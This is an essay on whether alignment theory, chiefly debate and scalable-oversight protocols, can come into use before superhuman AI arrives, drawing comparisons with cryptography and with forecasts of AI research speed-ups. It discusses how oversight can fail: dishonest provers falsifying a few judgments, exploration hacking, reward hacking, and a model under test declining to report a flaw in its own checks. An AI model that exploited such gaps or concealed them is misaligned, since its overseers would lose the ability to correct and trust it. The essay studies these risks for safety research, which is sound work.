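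Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a practical attack that proves false statements. They chose a program that computes the hash function itself, so it can compute the question in advance and prepare a false record that passes at exactly that point. The blog Cryptography Engineering discusses the consequences in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*.

A proof about an ideal system can mislead cryptographers too, but they could identify which idealisation had failed and look for ways to block the attack. There may be no line of code to inspect when a trained network departs from a theorem's ideal player.

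### Judges who share a mistake

Repeating a test helps catch a bluff only if each round gives the verifier a new chance to detect it. A judge who misses a flaw because of a misconception may miss it in every round, in which case extra rounds don't reduce the risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model judging near the limit of its competence may also fail to detect a flawed argument.

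The single-prover protocols work only for robust tasks, whose results survive a few wrong judgments. Yet Chen and colleagues' main example is a legal contract, and contracts can be very fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas.

In 2017, a US appeals court ruled for delivery drivers seeking overtime pay from a Maine dairy. State law denied overtime for a list of activities ending in "packing for shipment or distribution" of food. Without a comma after "shipment", the last item could be read as covering only packing, which the drivers didn't do.

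Suppose a contract has 2,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. Nine lawyers judge each clause and the majority decides. If each lawyer independently misjudges 5% of clauses, the majority is wrong about roughly one clause in 30,000 and has a 94% chance of judging the whole contract correctly. Now suppose one clause contains a trap like the missing comma, which 80% of lawyers overlook. The majority of nine will get that clause wrong 98% of the time, and adding lawyers makes the result worse because most of them make the same mistake.

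Adding lawyers doesn't make this task robust against a dishonest prover either. The prover can change the verdict by falsifying five of the 18,000 judgments. If the verifier rechecks a fraction $f$ of them, it misses all five with a probability of about $(1-f)^5$. To reduce that probability to 1%, it must recheck about 60% of the judgments, or 10,800. With one lawyer per clause, it would have to recheck 1,980.

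A question that tolerates more errors, such as whether most of the clauses follow standard wording, can be robust without any of this. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how redundancy could make other tasks robust.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving considers mistakes that human judges share. He assumes that judges are wrong about at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob, the debater trying to refute Alice, may overrule the judge's answers if he would do so on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. To check this, the protocol can save a copy of Bob and ask it about a random sample of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument holds no matter which answers Bob overrules within that limit.

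It is hard to decide which questions to count. Lawyers might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters could steer every dispute into that 1%. If Bob's limit is instead 1% of all legal questions, he may have too much power. For example, if questions about ship insurance make up only 0.5% of the total, he could overrule every relevant answer in a dispute over a ship's insurance contract, and Alice would lose even if she were right. A reader raised essentially this problem, using computer programs instead of contracts.

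The same reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions without an answer key. One reply was that larger and more expert teams could sometimes give better answers, which would allow a rough estimate. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would set the safety margin at about the highest level that still allowed useful progress, regardless of how often people are wrong.

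Training could make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes in the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. It also warns that AI systems with similar training may make the same errors, and that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine evidence from sources that tend to be wrong together.

Experiments may also have overstated how well human judges can oversee models. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

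People also make mistakes with cryptographic systems, such as losing keys and choosing bad passwords. But those errors let an attacker bypass the mathematics. An oversight protocol takes human judgments as inputs, so a theorem about debate can't correct a mistake that the full human review would also make.

### Attackers and paying users

Cryptographers learned not to trust a cipher just because its inventor can't break it. *AI safety mindset* quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, about a "brilliant encryption scheme" he devised at college in the early 1970s. Years later, he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

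The mathematics of alignment already gets some of this scrutiny. Outside researchers corrected the main theorem of prover-estimator debate within about a year, and ARC's contest attracted entrants with no connection to ARC. The UK AISI alignment team sketches safety arguments to find gaps, then tries to turn the gaps into precise problems that researchers in existing fields can work on. Its list of open problems includes finding a debate protocol that prevents exploration hacking and one that blocks questions designed to exploit human bias. Theorists can work on these two problems without access to a leading model.

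Attacking the trained systems is harder. A convincing break would be a model that passes a scheme's checks and then misbehaves, and producing one may take a lot of computing power. A break that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Outsiders also can't inspect most leading models as freely as they can a published cipher.

Alignment has an advantage over cryptography, however, because a developer's training partly determines whether an AI becomes an adversary at all, while a cipher's designer has no influence over who attacks it. An alignment scheme that would fail against the worst possible model could still be useful if training rarely produces anything like that model.

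Philanthropists and governments currently fund alignment theory in place of paying customers. Irving has announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for a new alignment research organisation, now called Resolution. Public money was enough to develop most of the mathematics behind succinct arguments before any blockchain company wanted them, so the lack of customers need not delay alignment theory at this stage.

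The first real use, however, requires an AI developer to accept the cost. Some oversight has obvious commercial value, since a critic that catches faulty code saves customers trouble. Protection against a model that behaves perfectly until a rare disaster is harder to sell. Without pressure from customers or regulators, a developer might well adopt the critic and leave out the expensive parts that support the guarantee.

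### Mathematical limits on agreement

Most alignment theorems show that something is possible. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) instead studies the minimum communication that alignment requires, even under ideal conditions. The model has $N$ people and AI systems that must agree on $M$ objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score to every possible state of the world. Participants exchange messages until their expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with a probability of failure below $\delta$.

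Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however intelligent they are. For one person and one AI with 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, ignoring the constant factor, this is about 27,000 bits, roughly a page of text. The bound becomes a barrier only if the number of objectives is enormous. With a separate objective for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts, it exceeds $10^{31}$ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. Nayebi concludes that developers cannot encode all human values and should look for a small set that people can agree on.

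A stronger bound also grows with $D$, the number of possible states. It applies when each message changes beliefs only gradually and the participants first establish a common prior (the same initial probabilities) by a particular method. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites an earlier result by Aaronson that two participants who start with a common prior need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, regardless of the number of states. With both tolerances at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, again ignoring constants.

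Nayebi considers it unrealistic to expect a person and an AI to start with identical beliefs. Training on human writing might bring their beliefs closer, but that training is itself communication, and the general bound still applies to the total communication.

If the participants have limited computing power, Nayebi's method could take about $10^{10^{13.28}}$ basic operations, a number with some 19 trillion digits, even with one objective, two participants, a common prior and very loose tolerances. But this is an upper bound for one method, and it doesn't show that every method would need so many operations. Similarly, the first PCP constructions didn't show that succinct arguments would always be impractical.

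Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods that learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling. If two participants disagree only about an event with a probability of one in a trillion, they may need on the order of a trillion samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi infers that a large enough world makes some reward hacking inevitable, meaning that an AI scores well by doing something its designers didn't want. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous situations instead of covering everything equally. The bound doesn't rule out ARC's approach, because that approach tries to estimate rare behaviour from a network's weights without relying on samples.

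*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the difficulty of verifying AI systems in general, but it accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. Program obfuscation in cryptography is a similar case, since the impossibility of the perfect version did not rule out a weaker one.

Nayebi proposes corrigibility as a more modest goal for alignment. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility involves few objectives, so developers would not have to encode every human value. They would still have to train a model to be corrigible, and people would still have to recognise when it needed correcting.

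## How much time is left and whether AI can shorten the wait

The first theorem about debate appeared in 2018. The median result in cryptography took 21 years to come into use, counting results that nobody used, and at that pace a developer would first rely on debate in 2039. Several forecasters expect AI to surpass human experts long before then, partly because AI is already speeding up research. That speedup might also shorten the wait for alignment theory to become usable.

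### Forecasts from November 2026

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After watching AI solve famous problems in mathematics, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

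Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel talked to two researchers who disagree about this. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. They mainly disagree about whether AI can keep accelerating its own improvement with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is still too weak to justify high confidence.

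The forecast of Christiano, who helped invent debate, is closer to Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

How fast debate would have to develop depends heavily on the forecast. The table shows how much faster the remaining work would have to go than comparable work did in cryptography, assuming a lag of either 18 years (the median of the successes alone) or 21 years.

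| Forecast | Years from 2026 | Speed-up needed, 18-year lag | Speed-up needed, 21-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's median, 2040 | 14 | none | none |
| Patel, 2030 | 4 | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| Kokotajlo, 2027 | 1 | 10 times | 13 times |

Combining the early dates with the historical pace of theory would be a mistake, because Patel's date is plausible only if AI makes research much faster, and some of that speedup would reach alignment theory. If Erdil is right, theorists may get less help from AI but will have more time.

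### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work, by about September 2028.

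However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive but matters less for current models, whose horizons are already beyond the easier range.

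A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap with OpenAI's figure stayed at 33 times, AI would reach any given horizon about five doublings, or 18 months, later. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

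METR has also tried to measure the acceleration of research directly, by having staff spend 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

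The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company may have changed a lot in a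 few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting kinds of help that the October measurements left out.

A twofold speed-up is therefore a reasonable estimate for one leading company, but the speed-up could be much smaller elsewhere. The estimate is also for improving AI models, which may be easier to accelerate than alignment theory.

### Working out the years left

The simplest way to estimate the remaining time is to subtract the years already passed from the median lag and divide the rest by the speed-up. If debate needs 21 years from 2018, 13 remain. If research went twice as fast, that would fall to 6.5 years, and at five times the speed it would fall to 2.6.

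The estimate of how much time is left depends almost as much on the start date as on how much AI speeds up the work. Debate's later theorems removed assumptions that no real system could meet, and the single-prover schemes are only a few months old.

| Starting point | Years left at the old pace | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with perfect players, 2018 | 13 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
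| Doubly efficient debate, 2023 | 18 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Single-prover schemes, 2026 | 21 | 10.5 | 4.2 |

With an 18-year lag, every figure in the second column is three years lower. The first row probably best matches the cryptographic dates, which also start with the earliest general proof and include the time spent improving it. A later theorem could still shorten the wait. Zcash came only three years after the encoding that made it practical, and one of the recent debate theorems could be a similar advance.

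Debate has already gone unused for eight years, but that doesn't change the estimate much. Half of the cryptographic results that were still unused after eight years had come into use by year 21. The lags varied widely, though. Among the seven results that came into use, the second-shortest lag was 12 years and the second-longest was 24, which would put debate's first use in 2030 or 2042.

Eliciting latent knowledge has no proof yet, so any estimate has to start from when researchers posed the problem. In cryptography, the median time from that point to use was 29 years. At that pace, a solution would come into use in 2050.

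All these figures assume that AI accelerates every part of the work equally. If it speeds up only a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, a wait of $T$ years becomes

$$T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right)$$

provided the stages follow one another. For the 13 years left to debate, this gives:

| Share of the work that speeds up | Twofold | Fivefold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 years | 2.6 years | 7 weeks |
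| 80% | 7.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 60% | 9.1 years | 6.8 years | 5.3 years |
| 40% | 10.4 years | 8.8 years | 7.9 years |

As AI speeds up some stages of the work, the stages it can't speed up soon take most of the time. To have debate in use by 2030, developers would have to finish all the remaining work in four years. If more than 31% of that work must go at the old pace, they would miss that date however much AI sped up the rest.

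Cryptography's history gives a rough idea of the share. The seven successes took a combined 120 years to go from proof to first real use, 71 before the first implementation and 49 after it. If AI mainly accelerates proofs and programming, the 60% row is perhaps the most realistic. The division is crude, because homomorphic encryption needed a lot of new mathematics after its first implementation, and multiparty computation lacked customers for much of the time before its first implementation.

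A first implementation may be a weaker sign than it used to be that a result is close to use. The 2012 systems for succinct arguments came after two decades of theory, whereas a small team with AI coding tools can now build a prototype for the paper that announces an idea. The median wait from first implementation to use was four years, which would put the rewinding protocol in use by 2030, but that date may be too early.

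Data from AI companies also suggest that the speed-up is uneven. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast on research engineering. METR's later measurement suggests that the overall effect has since grown.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If staff used to spend half their time programming, and each project still needs the same amount of other work, even instant programming could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that other work limits output less strictly than this, if the new code is as good and concise as the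 old. On that assumption, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. Kwa's note and the discussion of it also cover a less favourable case, in which staff test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Computing power could become another bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up without this bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of the objection that computing power limits progress, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. Proving theorems about debate takes little computing power compared with training a leading model. Testing whether real models learn to debate honestly takes much more, and alignment researchers would have to compete for it with teams making the models more capable.

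### Proofs and code

There is strong evidence that AI can speed up the mathematical part. Patel describes how an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts describes AI solutions to what she calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is an efficient method for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints. The number of arithmetic steps this method needs doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves a long-standing conjecture about shapes in many dimensions.

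Some obstacles in alignment theory are equally well defined. In prover-estimator debate, for example, the bound on the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in a claim. An AI could look for a protocol with a smaller bound, and a computer could check the proof. It might instead prove that no such protocol exists, which would save theorists years of searching.

But proving theorems faster doesn't guarantee that usable tools will arrive sooner. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication are impractical. In those cases, AI produced new feasibility results but didn't make older ones usable any sooner.

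AI has been more useful for practical work in cryptography and alignment. AI agents helped optimise the prover Flock and wrote a contestant's code for ARC's challenge. Guan and colleagues, who developed the rewinding protocol, disclose that AI wrote large portions of the code for their implementation and experiments. It also helped them draft and proofread the paper, search the literature and do numerical calculations. They reviewed all the text and code it produced, and state that "the theoretical model and construction were developed solely by the authors".

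The paper contains both the theorem and a working program, but AI is only part of the reason, because the team could reuse components from Flock, Binius and an older system called Ligero. The program also doesn't yet match the theorem. In the theorem, the prover's work grows in proportion to the computation, but this relies on a way of encoding data that is still impractical. The program uses a different encoding, which makes the prover's work grow slightly faster than the computation.

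The team did not use AI to find the central idea, but this doesn't show that AI couldn't have found it. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, argues more generally that AI systems have shown "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel replies that AI companies don't need powerful questions, because they care whether a training method works and can measure that. Even if that is right, it is little reassurance about alignment, where researchers still need to decide what an honest explanation is, or which human mistakes a protocol should tolerate, before they have anything to prove or measure.

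METR's tests suggest that current models are weak in the skills needed to turn a vague safety goal into a theorem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These skills may improve quickly.

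### Judgments, tests and adoption

Collecting human judgments looks like the slowest remaining stage, but for some tasks the time it takes depends mainly on money. For a fairly robust task, the rewinding protocol needs 77 checks per output. At a minute per check, labelling 10,000 outputs for training would take about 12,800 hours, which a hundred people could finish in a little over three weeks. For a less robust task, where false answers to only 1% of the questions could change the output, the same people would need more than two years.

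Hiring more people doesn't help when the experts share a blind spot. Some mistakes are noticed only through their consequences, such as a flawed contract clause that nobody questions until a dispute reaches court. Researchers could test evaluators on old problems with known outcomes, but a superhuman AI may produce arguments unlike anything in those problems.

AI may speed up public testing of the mathematics by looking for false theorems and loopholes in protocols, much as it found the flaw in HAWK. Testing trained models will probably remain slower, because researchers have to repeat much of it for each new model, and some failures may appear only after months of real use.

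How long it takes to agree on a standard depends on who has to agree. New cryptographic algorithms spread slowly, partly because each organisation's systems have to work with everyone else's. An AI company doesn't need anyone else's agreement to use debate in its own training, just as Google didn't need it to watermark Gemini's text. A common standard would matter if governments wanted to compare companies' safety claims, and AI can't do much to speed up negotiations between governments.

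Developers may still be unwilling to use the method, as OpenAI was with its watermark, and faster research could make them less willing. If a company releases a new model every three months, a six-week check takes up half the time between releases, and a competitor that skips it gains a large advantage.

### Faster research also brings the danger closer

Suppose that without AI's help, debate would be ready in 13 years and AI too capable to supervise would arrive in 8. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the waits shrink to 6.5 and 4 years, and debate is still late. Speeding up both equally never changes which comes first. For debate to be ready first in this example, alignment research would have to speed up more than 1.6 times as much as capability research.

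AI could speed up alignment theory more than capability research, because theory needs less computing power and Lean can check the proofs. It could also do the reverse, because capability research has far more money and staff, and companies can measure its results directly. So far, the measured acceleration is in capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also concludes that they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

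Faster progress in mathematics can also weaken the tools, which is why Guan and colleagues question whether scalable oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions at all.

Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress on leading models until security and alignment are ready. If 60% of the remaining work on debate went five times as fast, it would take 6.8 years, almost three years too long if Patel's forecast is right. A three-year pause would close that gap if theorists could keep using existing AI systems. It would also give people time for the stages that AI can't accelerate. But companies and governments might not agree to a pause, and negotiating one would take time too.

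### Checking alignment research done by AI

AI can shorten the wait only if people can tell whether its work is good. Suppose a project takes ten months of research and one month of checking. If AI did the research instantly, the checking would limit the speed-up to 11 times, which would be enough under almost any forecast of how much time is left. But if checking a conceptual argument takes as long as developing it, the limit is 2 times. It might therefore be most useful to give AI the tasks that are quick to check and leave people more time for the others. This would help only until the slow checks took up all of their time.

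Using other AI systems as reviewers could raise the limit, but the models did poorly at scoring philosophical arguments, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that similar systems may overlook the same mistakes. A developer could first test the reviewers on arguments in which people have planted errors. Passing that test would not show that the reviewers can catch errors no person would think to plant.

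Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem for mistakes in the mathematics. For example, trying to formalise the main theorem on prover-estimator debate in Lean would probably have exposed the error in its first version before publication. But a valid proof doesn't help if a company's system breaks the theorem's assumptions. This could happen if a developer rewinds a model but forgets to restore a file where the model keeps notes.

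AI could help find such mismatches, and people could often confirm them easily, in this case by opening the file. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The AI may have missed the problem, or, if it is a copy of the model under test, it may have a reason not to report it.
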